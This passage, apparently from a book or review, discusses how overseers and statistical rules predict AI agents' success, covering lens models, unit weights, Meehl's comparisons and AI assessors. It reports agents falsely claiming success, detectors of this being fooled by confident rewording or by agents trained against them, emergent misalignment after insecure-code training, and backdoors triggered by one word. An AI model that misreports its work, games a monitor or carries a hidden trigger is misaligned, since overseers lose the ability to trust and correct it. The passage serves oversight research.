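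The committee's figure is weak evidence because it covers only 23 students. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.24 to 0.56, which includes the results of both rules. The committee had admitted all 23, so its ratings of them may have varied little, which would lower the correlation.

More surprisingly, equal weights beat the regression, even though the regression's weights came from actual outcomes. Dawes explains that the exact weights matter little as long as their signs are right, and that a regression on a small sample estimates the weights badly.

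The choice of weights can make little difference to accuracy. Suppose, as an invented example, that three cues have validities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30 and correlate with one another at 0.30. The best rule gives the first cue almost four times as much weight as the third, and its predictions correlate with the outcome at 0.57. With equal weights, the correlation is 0.55. A regression has to estimate the weights, and with few cases the estimation errors reduce accuracy by more than this difference. It needs about 50 cases, or 17 per cue, before it is likely to predict new cases better than equal weights do.

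That agrees with Dawes's rule that a regression needs 15 to 20 cases per cue to beat unit weights. The rule is less reliable when one cue is much better than the others. In the worked example, a regression would match unit weights with only about 10 cases in total. With 20 cases, it would reach about 0.54 on new cases.

Dawes concludes that people are still needed to choose the cues and to know whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, since the rule only adds them up. He and Bernard Corrigan had also concluded in earlier work that the skill lies in choosing the variables.

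Adding cues together works well if more of each cue is always a good sign, or always a bad one, whatever the other cues are, even if the relationship isn't a straight line. An analyst can often recode a cue that doesn't meet this condition, for example by replacing an answer's length with its distance from a typical length. If a cue is a good sign on some tasks and a bad one on others, as a confident tone may be, it needs a separate weight for each kind of task.

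### Replacing the overseer with a model of her

If nobody has recorded the outcomes, the analyst can fit a regression to the overseer's forecasts and use the regression's predictions instead. This model of the judge uses the overseer's weights but applies them identically every time, so its consistency is perfect and its correlation with the outcomes is G·R_e, or 0.34 in the worked example.

Dawes reports that Lewis Goldberg modeled the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists, who used personality test scores to judge whether psychiatric patients were neurotic or psychotic. Twenty-six of the 29 models were more accurate than the psychologists they were based on. Average accuracy rose slightly, from 0.28 to 0.31.

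Libby reported an exception in 1976. He gave 43 loan officers five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and asked them which 30 would go bankrupt within three years. The officers classified 74 percent of the firms correctly, models of their judgments classified 72 percent correctly, and 77 percent of the officers did better than their own models. Goldberg noticed that many of the ratios had very skewed distributions. After he rescaled them and refitted the models, 72 percent of the models did better than the officers. Word counts and numbers of past runs are often skewed too, so an analyst should check their distributions before building a model of an overseer.

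Two meta-analyses suggest that the gain is common but modest. Karelaia and Hogarth found an average correlation with outcomes of 0.64 for models of judges and 0.55 for the judges themselves. The advantage was larger when judges were inconsistent, when outcomes were more predictable and when the researcher supplied the cues. An overseer who reads free text has to find her own cues, so a model of her judgments would probably help less. The 0.64 is also probably somewhat too high, because Karelaia and Hogarth calculated it from the same cases that supplied the weights. They caution that only new cases can properly test such models.

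*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) left out studies in which judges received feedback, because people rarely get it in practice. The models did better than the judges in 42 of 52 tasks, with an average gain of 0.07. In a slightly smaller set of studies, correcting for measurement error and other flaws raised the estimated gain to 0.23. Kaufmann and Wittmann consider the corrected figure more accurate, but 0.07 seems a better guide for an analyst, who has to work with imperfect measurements.

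The gain need not come from the judge's expertise. Dawes first argued that a model extracts the valid principles that a judge follows imperfectly, but he withdrew that explanation in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), writing "I was wrong." For each data set, he had built 10,000 rules with random weights, fixing only the direction of each cue. Models of the judges did not do clearly better than these random rules, as they should have if the judges' weights contained real expertise.

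| Prediction | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Illinois grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
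| Artificial values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | Not given |

Random weights did better on average than the models of the judges in three of the five comparisons, and equal weights did better in all five. In the worked example, random weights with the right directions would average 0.38, compared with 0.34 for the model of the overseer. Since her weights are slightly worse than random ones, all of the model's gain comes from consistency.

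Unit weights are as consistent as a model of the judge, and they require knowing only the direction of each cue. A model of the judge is more useful when the cues differ greatly in importance and the overseer has some idea which ones matter. Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, recommends such a model only when outcome data are missing or poor. He advises modeling at least five experts, using more than 100 real cases, and starting with the median of the experts' weights.

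The model reproduces the overseer's mistakes as well as her knowledge. Armstrong describes a 1917 study in which experts rated 500 ears of corn to predict the crop. A model matched their ratings closely, but its predictions were only weakly related to the yield because the experts gave too much weight to ear length. In a later study, 15 psychiatrists predicted which of 40 patients would become violent. Suspiciousness correlated at 0.49 with their predictions and at −0.03 with actual assaults. A model of these psychiatrists would make the same mistake with every patient.

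Greater consistency can even make forecasts worse. In the nine-problem analysis of GPT-4o's choices, people's average predictions had an achievement of −0.51, while their own choices had a validity of −0.59. A model that predicted from those choices alone would have an achievement of −0.59, because it would remove the inconsistency that had partly offset people's mistake of expecting GPT-4o to choose as they did.

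A model also omits any valid information the overseer uses that isn't on the list of cues. If residual agreement in the worked example were 0.20, the overseer's achievement would be 0.36, slightly better than her model's 0.34.

### Assessors of AI systems

AI researchers call a predictor of another system's success an assessor. To build one, they run the AI system on many tasks, score the results, describe each task by a set of cues, and train a program to predict the score from the cues. The assessor can then predict the system's score on a new task before the system attempts it.

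*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) built assessors for 15 AI systems using 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. An AI system rated each question on 18 demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, and how unusual the question was. Most ratings fell between 0 (no demand) and 5. For instance, a puzzle about someone's false belief may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. The assessors used these 18 ratings as cues, along with a nineteenth for how hard the answer was to guess.

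They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on these 19 cues. They also trained two assessors on the text of the questions. One was a random forest that used word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. The other was a fine-tuned language model, Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows how well each assessor separated successes from failures, measured by AUC. The averages give more weight to the more accurate systems.

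| Assessor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 cues | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Six most useful cues | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Three cues: unusualness, volume of work, difficulty of guessing | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Base rate | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The assessor with coded cues kept most of its accuracy on new material, while the one with word embeddings fell to about the level of guessing. Word embeddings may mainly identify which benchmark a question comes from, which doesn't help when the benchmark is new. Training with coded cues was also fast, taking about four seconds per system on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned language model. The six-cue version did almost as well as the full one on new benchmarks, so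 an analyst may not need a long list of cues.

Predictions held up better on new benchmarks for some systems than for others. The AUC for GPT-4o fell only from 0.88 to 0.83, but for OpenAI's o1, which reasons before answering, it fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues attribute part of the decline to a shortage of very hard questions. This problem is probably worse for today's systems, which would get few of the same questions wrong and so give a predictor few errors to learn from.

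Assessors did much worse in *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), which tested 12 text-based assessors on each of 41 AI systems. Most of the 492 combinations did about as well as guessing or predicting the base rate. The best had an AUC of about 0.7, and performance was worse on a new benchmark. These assessors had to predict success within one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, while the questions in the other study came from 20 benchmarks that varied widely in difficulty. It is easier to tell that an olympiad problem is harder than a reading exercise than to tell which of two law questions is harder. An airline supervisor faces the harder prediction problem because all of her cases are bookings, so she should expect less than the 0.84 in the table.

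An assessor can also classify a run after it has finished. *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?* (2026) trained a logistic regression on the frequencies of words and word pairs in an agent's instructions and record of actions. The regression correctly classified 82.2 percent of 512 new runs. The training data included 13,248 scored runs, more than most overseers will have, but prediction took only about a millisecond per run on an ordinary processor.

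The AI system's forecast of its own success could be another cue, but it is a poor substitute for a predictor. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), every system tested overestimated its success on 1,140 programming tasks. If a system's optimism is uniform, the regression can correct it. The regression can also use other self-ratings. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), Wang asked 12 AI systems to rate several aspects of a task as well as their confidence. Ratings of effort best predicted failure on reasoning tasks, while ratings of ability and confidence were best on factual recall tasks.

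### Predicting a new system

There is less evidence on how well an assessor transfers to another AI system. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) trained AI systems to decide which problems they could solve. When Qwen3-1.7B used a predictor trained for it, it accepted a share of problems 0.3 percentage points above its accuracy. With a predictor trained for the stronger Qwen3-8B, the gap was 11 points. An airline that switched to a cheaper agent and kept the old predictor could similarly overestimate the new agent.

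The trained predictors had learned more than how hard the problems were in general. Each predictor's decisions still correlated with the success of the system it was trained to predict, at 0.22 to 0.32, after the researchers controlled for another system's success on the same problems. With the two systems swapped, the correlations were only 0.04 to 0.09. A predictor trained for an old system may still help rank tasks for a new one, but the analyst needs runs from the new system to correct forecasts that are too high or too low overall and to find that system's particular weaknesses.

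### Testing the predictor

The analyst has to test a predictor on cases that were not used to build it. If the same request appears in both the fitting and validation sets, the test partly measures memorization, so all runs of one request should stay in the same set. The word-frequency study did this by assigning 711 tasks to fitting and 177 to validation. Testing on cases that came after the fitting data is even better, because an overseer will use the predictor on future requests.

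The test cases should also resemble the overseer's work. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that a system's success at predicting some facts in a data set often didn't carry over to another fact in the same data, so good results on seat changes don't validate a predictor for refunds. *Beyond the high score* (2025) points out that a different mix of cases can also change an assessor's weights. The analyst should therefore repeat the test when customers start making different requests.

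A small test set can't show which of two similarly accurate predictors is better. With 100 test cases, a correlation of 0.60 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.46 to 0.71. So the analyst in the worked example couldn't tell whether the regression was really better than past success alone, and might as well use the simpler rule.

The second check is calibration. The analyst groups test cases with similar forecasts and compares each group's average forecast with its success rate. Unit weights produce a score rather than a probability, so the analyst first groups earlier cases by score and uses each group's success rate as the forecast for new cases with similar scores. If no outcomes are available for earlier cases, unit weights can only rank cases.

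The third check compares the predictor's Brier score with the score from always predicting the base rate. When a system succeeds 90 percent of the time, always predicting the base rate scores 0.09, so a predictor with that score is no better. When the system succeeds 60 percent of the time, the base rate scores 0.24, and 0.09 would be excellent. Raw accuracy needs the same comparison. The 82.2 percent accuracy from word frequencies would mean little if the agent had succeeded in 80 percent of its runs.

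A predictor that passes these tests still needs a cutoff for which cases to check. Pacchiardi and colleagues plot the system's accuracy on the cases an assessor accepts against the share it rejects. From this plot, an analyst can read how many cases an overseer must check to keep errors among the rest below a chosen limit. Their best combinations accepted many questions at a 20 percent error limit but far fewer at 10 percent. An airline that tolerates very few wrong refunds may therefore need its supervisor to check most refunds, even with a useful predictor.

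## When statistical predictors beat overseers and when they do not

A statistical predictor that beats the base rate may still do worse than the overseer whose forecasts it would replace. Researchers have compared human predictions with those of statistical rules since the 1920s, mostly in medicine, education and criminal justice. They have rarely done this for AI behavior, so an analyst has to judge how far the older results apply to AI.

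### A fair contest

A comparison is fair only if the overseer and the rule predict the same cases. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, left out studies in which the formula had to predict for everyone but clinicians could reserve judgment on some people, because the clinicians could then skip the hardest cases. If the airline supervisor answers "can't tell" for some refunds, the analyst should either require a probability or exclude those refunds from the rule's score too.

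The overseer and the statistical rule should also have the same cues. Where that is impossible, it is better for the overseer to have more. Suppose the overseer reads the agent's whole message while the rule uses only three coded cues. If the rule still predicts more accurately, a lack of information can't explain why she did worse. If she predicts more accurately, the analyst can't tell whether she combined the cues better or had more information.

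Neither the overseer nor the rule must have seen the outcomes beforehand, so the rule's weights must come from other cases. The forecasts also must not influence the outcomes. Dawes gives the example of a waiter who expects a table to tip badly, neglects it and gets the small tip he predicted. An overseer who doubts an agent and makes the booking herself has a different problem, because she never learns whether the agent would have succeeded.

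### Meehl's result and the later counts

The earliest comparison known to Grove and Meehl dates from 1928 and covers 3,000 people paroled in Illinois. The sociologist Burgess counted how many of 21 recorded facts about each person were favorable or unfavorable. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

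In a 1943 study, college counselors predicted first-year grades after interviewing each student and reading a thick file on them. An equation with two cues, an aptitude test score and the high school record, did about as well for women and better for men. In a 1941 study, a 30-item scale predicted how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. The published figures imply that the scale was right for about 81 percent of the 343 patients and the hospital's psychiatrists for about 45 percent. Many of the items were psychiatrists' impressions of the patient, so the scale replaced only the last step of their work, combining the information into a prediction.

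When Meehl reviewed the field in 1954, he had about 20 such comparisons. The statistical method did at least as well as the clinicians in all of them. (He had scored one for the clinicians, but a later correction of its statistics made it a tie.)

Grove and colleagues later collected 136 studies with 617 comparisons, and published the full meta-analysis in 2000. Grove and Meehl reported in 1996 that the rule was more accurate in 64 of the studies, the clinicians were more accurate in 8, and the two were about equally accurate in the other 64. They counted one as more accurate only if the gap was at least about as large as 60 percent correct against 50 percent, or a correlation of 0.57 against 0.50. The eight studies that favored the clinicians had nothing obvious in common, and neither experience nor professional training made much difference.

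The ties count slightly in favor of the rules, because the clinicians in most of the studies had all the information the rule had and more, and a rule usually costs less to apply. But nearly half of the studies found no substantial difference, which an overseer should keep in mind when reading that rules "almost always win."

Dawes argues that the rules succeed because people are good at choosing and coding information but bad at combining it. In his clearest example, expert doctors coded biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each case. Their ratings had no relation to how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features they had coded did predict survival.

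Contrary to Meehl, *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concluded that rules for diagnosing disease were rarely superior to physicians' judgment. No rule both missed fewer diagnoses than the physicians and ruled out the disease in more people. One reason may be that a rule's fixed cutoff differs from the physician's, so one misses fewer cases while the other raises fewer false alarms. Physicians also examine the patient, which gives them cues that a short rule leaves out.

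*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reports that the evidence from criminal courts is mixed too. Experiments give people and algorithms the same short case descriptions, which leave out much of what a judge sees. Researchers who study real decisions have to guess what detained defendants would have done if released. The tools are only moderately accurate, with AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial instruments. Given all this work, it is reasonable to expect a rule to match or modestly beat a person when both rely on the same coded cues, but it is unclear which will do better when the person has much more information.

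### Objections to using a rule

Grove and Meehl argue that group statistics are relevant to individual cases, while clinicians have often objected that statistics describe groups and clinicians deal with individuals. Grove and Meehl imagine a dictator who forces a prisoner to play Russian roulette with one of two revolvers. One has a single live round and five empty chambers, and the other has five live rounds and one empty chamber. Even though the prisoner will play only once, it matters which revolver he picks.

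The objection does involve a real difficulty, because every case belongs to many groups. A refund may be one of all the refunds the agent has made, one of those above $500, or one of those above $500 on a partner airline, and each group has its own success rate. Narrower groups resemble the case more closely but contain fewer examples. Ten yes-or-no facts define 1,024 groups, most of which would be empty in an airline's records. A regression avoids this problem by estimating one weight per fact, but it assumes that their effects add together.

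Averages can hide the best judges, but few individuals beat even simple rules in two of these studies. Of the 29 clinical psychologists described earlier, five beat unit weights and none beat a regression. Of the 43 loan officers who predicted bankruptcies, nine beat a rule that used only the ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities. An overseer may be as good as those nine, but she would need a record of her own forecasts to know it.

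Dawes argues that a statistical rule's low accuracy is no evidence that a person could do better, since much of the outcome may be impossible to predict. He was answering a university dean who dismissed a rule for predicting graduate students' success by saying "twice nothing is nothing", because the rule's correlation with later ratings was only about 0.4 and the admissions committee's was 0.2. With an AI system, an analyst can measure directly how much of the behavior varies by chance by running the system repeatedly on the same input.

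Another worry is that a statistical rule fitted in one setting won't work in another. Grove and Meehl reply that clinicians also formed their habits elsewhere, and that slightly wrong weights reduce accuracy only slightly. This reply is weaker for AI systems, because the weights can change more than slightly from one system to another. For example, people's own choices were a negative cue to GPT-4o's choices and a positive cue to GPT-4o mini's, so a rule fitted to one model would give this cue the wrong sign for the other.

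### The cost of an irrelevant cue

An overseer can lose even to the base rate, the simplest predictor of all, if she adjusts her forecasts for a cue that has no validity. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82 percent of the school mathematics questions, with hardly any relation to how difficult people found them. Someone who had forecast 82 percent for every question would have had an expected Brier score of

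0.82 × 0.18 = 0.148

Suppose a second forecaster also averages 82 percent but goes higher on easy questions and lower on hard ones, so that her forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.15. If difficulty is unrelated to the outcomes, the variance of her forecasts is pure error, and her score is

0.148 + 0.15² = 0.170

The overseer thought about every question and still did worse than someone who read none of them. Difficulty had a very slight validity, about 0.04 in the direction people expected, but that would improve her score only to 0.166.

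The formula for the Brier score also shows when adjusting is worthwhile. If the average forecast is right, adjustments help only when their correlation with the outcomes exceeds the standard deviation of the forecasts divided by twice that of the outcomes:

0.15 ÷ (2 × 0.38) = 0.20

A correlation of 0.07 is enough when the standard deviation is 0.05. An overseer who is unsure whether a cue is valid should therefore adjust for it only a little.

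People have lost to a constant forecast in practice, as the students did who predicted an AI system's spaceship landings for Kandul and colleagues.

### Direct comparisons on AI behavior

No published study appears to have had people and a trained assessor predict the same AI system's behavior on the same cases. Assessors have been compared with other predictors, though. For example, *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (2025) cites work in which assessors predicted success on more than 100 language tasks better than the AI systems' own confidence did. Zhou and colleagues, who built assessors from ratings of 18 task demands, separately discuss how well people foresee AI failures but don't compare people with the assessors. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, the systems' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than people did, but that confidence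 isn't a rule an overseer could apply to coded cues.

*A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, 2023) is a public game whose format suits a comparison between human forecasters and a statistical model. Players read a question, such as what the capital of France is, and enter the probability that GPT-4 answers it correctly. Everyone forecasts the same system, and the outcomes are on record. If enough players' forecasts were available, an analyst could code the questions and compare the players with a regression, but no pooled results seem to have appeared. The game would now be a historical exercise because, as Carlini warns players, the answers come from GPT-4 as it was at launch.

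The closest comparison with human experts involves predicting the results of research on AI systems rather than a system's individual answers. For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two methods for getting an AI system to ignore its safety rules. The task was to predict which idea had done better on a set of benchmarks. For 45 pairs on language topics, five specialists per topic spent about nine minutes on each judgment.

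| Forecaster | Correct, out of 45 |
|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 22 (48.9%) |
| Best expert on each topic | 27 (60.0%) |
| Trained predictor | 29 (64.4%) |

The predictor was a version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and aided by a program that searched older papers, so its result is not evidence that a simple rule can beat experts. It got seven more pairs right than the majority did, a gap that could be due to chance with only 45 pairs. Wen and colleagues picked the best experts by their results on these same pairs, which makes those experts look better than they were. The predictor was right on 77 percent of the full set of 1,585 pairs, but no people judged that set. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that a much smaller trained system reached almost the same accuracy, 77.1 percent, on the paper's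 own collection of pairs.

The experts agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict. Each expert's answer matched the majority's 75 percent of the time, while five people answering by coin toss would match their own majority 69 percent of the time.

Wen and colleagues also report that mathematical complexity often misled the experts but not the trained predictor. They tested this on pairs in which the more mathematical idea had failed. Anyone who gives complexity some weight will do badly on such pairs, even if it is a valid cue overall. The test therefore shows that experts use the cue, but whether they should ignore it depends on its validity across all the pairs.

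Researchers occasionally ask others to forecast a result before releasing it. The best-known example for AI behavior concerns the effects of a small amount of extra training. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose solutions contained security flaws. The retrained model then gave harmful or hostile answers to 20 percent of a set of questions unrelated to code. One such answer was that AI should enslave humans. The rate was 0 percent for the original GPT-4o and about 50 percent for the newer GPT-4.1 after retraining.

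Owain Evans, one of the researchers, told 80,000 Hours that his team had first run a small survey without revealing the result, and that the respondents did not expect it. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by another team, describes the respondents as experts and says they found the result highly unexpected. Neither account gives the numerical forecasts needed to calculate a Brier score. A statistical predictor would have done little better, because the original system's record contained no misaligned answers and a rule fitted to it would have forecast a rate close to zero.

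### AI judges against a trained detector

Some stronger evidence for simple rules comes from agents that falsely report success, though here the rule was compared with AI systems. Advani had five of them, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, read records of customer-service runs and judge whether the agent had completed the task. The rule was a detector that counts words and word pairs in the agent's closing message and passes the counts to a set of decision trees. In a second benchmark, AppWorld, agents handle tasks in personal apps such as email and payments. They write no closing message, so the detector used the sequence of commands they sent to the apps.

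| Benchmark | Runs to tell apart | Best AI judge (AUC) | Detector on new tasks (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | False successes and real successes | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| AppWorld (personal apps) | False successes and admitted failures | 0.54 | 0.95 |

The judges' 0.64 and the detector's 0.95 are not comparable because they come from different benchmarks. The AppWorld detector also had a task that few overseers face. All of those runs had failed, and the detector only had to work out whether the agent had recorded a success or a failure, which an overseer can find out by reading the agent's status report. The customer-service runs are much closer to the overseer's problem of deciding whether a claim of success is true.

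The detector's practical advantage on those runs is probably smaller than the published figures suggest. When each method flagged the 10 percent of runs it found most suspicious, the detector caught 72 percent of the false successes and the best judge caught 13 percent. But the published rates of correct flags show that false successes made up about 7 percent of the detector's runs and nearly half of the judge's. A perfect judge that flagged a tenth of its runs could therefore catch only about 21 percent of the false successes.

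Assuming that scores follow bell curves of equal width allows a fairer comparison of the judge and the detector. If 7 percent of runs are false successes and a tenth of runs are flagged, the judge's AUC of 0.64 corresponds to catching about 20 percent of the false successes, and the detector's AUC of 0.83 on new tasks corresponds to about 46 percent. The published 72 percent fits an AUC of 0.94, which the detector reached when runs of the same tasks appeared in both the training and the test data. On new tasks, the detector would therefore catch somewhat more than twice as many false successes as the judge, still a large gain for a program that needs about a millisecond per run.

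The detector had learned from thousands of runs with known outcomes, while the judges had only their instructions. This put the judges at a disadvantage regardless of how they combined cues. More information about the task didn't help them, since the best judge scored 0.63 when it received the full specification. Nobody knows how the airline supervisor would compare with the detector or the judges. She might be taken in by confident wording, as the judges were, or she might notice that the message omits a confirmation number. Human readers would have to judge the same runs to settle this.

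### The broken leg

People should beat a rule when they know a rare, decisive fact that the rule ignores. In Meehl's example, a regression gives a professor a 0.84 probability of going to the movies on Friday night. If we then learn that he broke his leg a few days ago and is immobile in a hip cast, it would be absurd to keep forecasting 0.84.

Grove and Meehl accept the example but deny that it justifies most exceptions. When a person and a rule each predict success or failure, their accuracy can differ only because of the cases where they disagree. If people were right in most of these cases, they would beat the rule overall. They generally don't, so their departures from the rule must generally be wrong at least as often as they are right.

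This argument leaves room for good exceptions, because people disagree with rules for more than one reason. Imagine that the supervisor and a rule disagree on 200 out of 1,000 runs:

| Reason for disagreeing | Runs | Supervisor right | Rule right |
|---|---|---|---|
| She knows a decisive fact | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| She weights the same cues differently | 180 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 200 | 98 | 102 |

She loses to the rule by four cases. If she had departed from it only in the 20 runs where she knew a decisive fact, she would have beaten it by 16. If she had followed the rule in those 20 runs and kept her other predictions the same, she would have done even worse.

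A broken leg is a good reason to override a statistical prediction because anyone can see the cast and everyone knows what it prevents. An overseer should likewise make exceptions only for facts that are plain to see and whose effects are known. If the supervisor has a notice from the payment company that no refund has gone through since noon, she can safely ignore a rule that gives the agent's 2 p.m. refund a 90 percent chance. An odd phrase in the closing message doesn't justify an exception, because she can only guess what it means.

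When overseers make exceptions to a statistical rule, they are likely to remember the ones that worked. They also notice the rule's blunders more than the errors it prevents. Dawes recalls a veterans' hospital that stopped using a formula for telling neurosis from psychosis because it made obvious errors, although no clinician was known to have done better. Counting all exceptions, right and wrong, would correct this impression. In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had examined whether deliberate exceptions help. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges now often override risk scores, but that there is still little evidence on when this improves their decisions.

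### Information that the rule lacks

Less dramatic facts can also give people an advantage if they add up over many cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi divide what influences a judge beyond the recorded data into useful information, such as a gang tattoo, and noise, such as a defendant's manner or the judge's own fatigue. The algorithm uses neither, so a judge who looks beyond the data gains an advantage only if the useful information outweighs the noise.

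In the lens model, useful information of this kind appears as residual agreement (C). In the worked example, a C of 0.20 was enough to lift the overseer from 0.26 to 0.36, just above a model of her own judgments. The lens model equation also shows how much private information she would need to match each of the predictors:

| Predictor | Its correlation with outcomes | C she would need to match it |
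|---|---|---|
| Model of her own judgments | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Unit weights | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Past success alone | 0.60 | 0.66 |

Karelaia and Hogarth found that C averaged 0.13 to 0.17 among people who had to find their own cues and among experts. With a C in that range, the overseer would predict about as well as a model of herself and worse than the better rules. This result depends on her poor weights, and an overseer whose weights were nearly right would need much less private information to beat the statistical predictors.

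The overseer's advantage may also be temporary. If the supervisor does well because she notices missing confirmation numbers, an analyst can add this cue to the list and refit the rule. The same applies to any other information that someone can code.

### Rare behaviors

A statistical rule is hard to fit when the event it predicts has rarely happened. The telecom runs contained only 15 false successes, so Advani left them out of the main test of how well a detector transfers from one kind of service to another. If there are no recorded cases, a fitted rule has no basis for distinguishing the dangerous requests from the rest. Even 1,000 runs without an unauthorized refund are compatible with a true rate of up to 3 in 1,000.

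A statistical predictor can get a good Brier score without being able to tell when a rare event will happen. If unauthorized refunds occur once in 1,000 requests, a constant forecast of 0.1 percent scores about 0.001, close to the perfect score of 0, but it doesn't show which requests will lead to one. An overseer can reason about causes instead. For example, she may know that the agent can issue vouchers without approval, and so expect trouble when a customer asks to exchange one for cash, even though this has never happened.

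When a failure is rare, an overseer's reasoning has to produce very few false alarms to be useful. Suppose an overseer flags 80 percent of the requests that lead to an unauthorized refund and only 5 percent of the others. If one request in 1,000 leads to such a refund, about one in 63 of her warnings is correct. That may be acceptable if checking a warning takes seconds, but not if each warning delays a customer by a day.

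Rare triggers can make both the statistical rule and the overseer predict wrongly. Betley and colleagues found that extra training can produce a system that misbehaves only when a particular word appears in the user's message. A rule based on a record of messages without that word would predict safe behavior. An overseer who has learned the word can treat its appearance as a broken-leg cue and override the rule, but if she doesn't know the word, her forecast will be as wrong as the rule's.

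### After an update

The detector of false successes gives some idea of how quickly a rule loses accuracy as AI systems change. When Advani trained it on runs by two systems from 2024 and tested it on systems from 2026, its AUC was at most 0.73, compared with 0.83 on new tasks when the systems were of the same generation. The benchmark had also changed, so the change in systems may not explain the whole drop. The detector's AUC on the newer systems was still higher than the best AI judge's 0.64.

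A smaller change of system reduced the detector's performance less. When it was trained on seven systems and tested on an eighth, its AUC averaged 0.91, though the other systems had also attempted the eighth system's tasks. Performance fell further when the detector moved between airline and retail service, with an AUC below 0.70. In that case, 50 to 100 labeled runs each of successes and false successes brought the AUC of a simple regression back up to between 0.79 and 0.83. An airline that replaces its agent could collect that many successes fairly quickly, but if false successes are rare, collecting enough of them may take months.

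During that wait, the overseer has an advantage only if she knows about the update and has some idea of its effect. She may have read that the new agent asks for confirmation before it cancels a booking, which no rule fitted to the old agent could take into account. But knowing about a change is often not enough. The people surveyed about the insecure-code experiment were asked about a specific change in training and still did not foresee its effect.

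### Behavior that responds to the score

A rule may also stop working because someone starts to use it. If a developer rewards agents for messages that a detector classifies as honest, the agents may learn to write such messages without doing more of the work. The words the detector counts would then lose their validity, but it would still give them the same weights.

There is little direct evidence on this. In a preliminary test, Advani rewrote admissions of failure in the style of confident reports of success. This reversed the verdicts of both the detectors and the AI judges in roughly 20 to 25 percent of cases. The test changed only the style, and no agent had trained against the detectors, so a determined attempt might fool them more often.

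Human readers may be just as easy to fool, since they also give confident wording a lot of weight. Their advantage is that they can change what they look at. A supervisor who begins to suspect the messages can check the booking database to see whether a refund was recorded, regardless of how the agent describes it.

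## Improving overseers' forecasts

Checking the booking database gives the supervisor a better cue, but that is the right remedy only if her old cues were poor predictors of the AI's behavior. An analyst should therefore compute the lens model statistics before choosing a remedy.

### Low matching: teaching the right weights

An overseer with low matching (G) needs to learn which cues deserve weight. Researchers have tried to teach this with several kinds of feedback. With outcome feedback, a judge learns what happened after each forecast. Cognitive feedback describes the judge's own policy. The overseer in the worked example would learn that they give human difficulty twice the weight of past success. Task information describes the environment. The same overseer would learn that past success has a validity of 0.60 and human difficulty only −0.10.

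Karelaia and Hogarth compared the first and last blocks of trials in learning studies, which had about 100 trials on average. The table shows the gains in achievement and in G·R_s, the part of achievement that depends on the judge.

| Feedback | G·R_s at the start | Gain in G·R_s | r_a at the start | Gain in r_a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task information | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| None | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
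| Cognitive feedback | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Outcome feedback | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.15 |

They conclude that task information works best. The raw gains exaggerate its advantage, because the people who received it started lowest and had the most room to improve. After controlling for starting levels and features of the task, Karelaia and Hogarth found that task information added about 0.1 to G·R_s but had no reliable effect on achievement. Outcome and cognitive feedback had no reliable effect on either. (The large gains without feedback come from only ten environments.)

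People probably learn slowly from outcome feedback because one result can't show which of several cues misled them. Earlier research cited by Karelaia and Hogarth found that such feedback helps in simple tasks, such as those with two cues, but not in complex and uncertain ones. However, people can learn to discount a single prominent cue. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), an AI gave answers with varying levels of stated confidence, and participants judged whether each answer was right. When the AI was overconfident, participants at first accepted 62 percent of its wrong answers. By the late trials, they accepted 19 percent of the wrong answers and 92 percent of the right ones.

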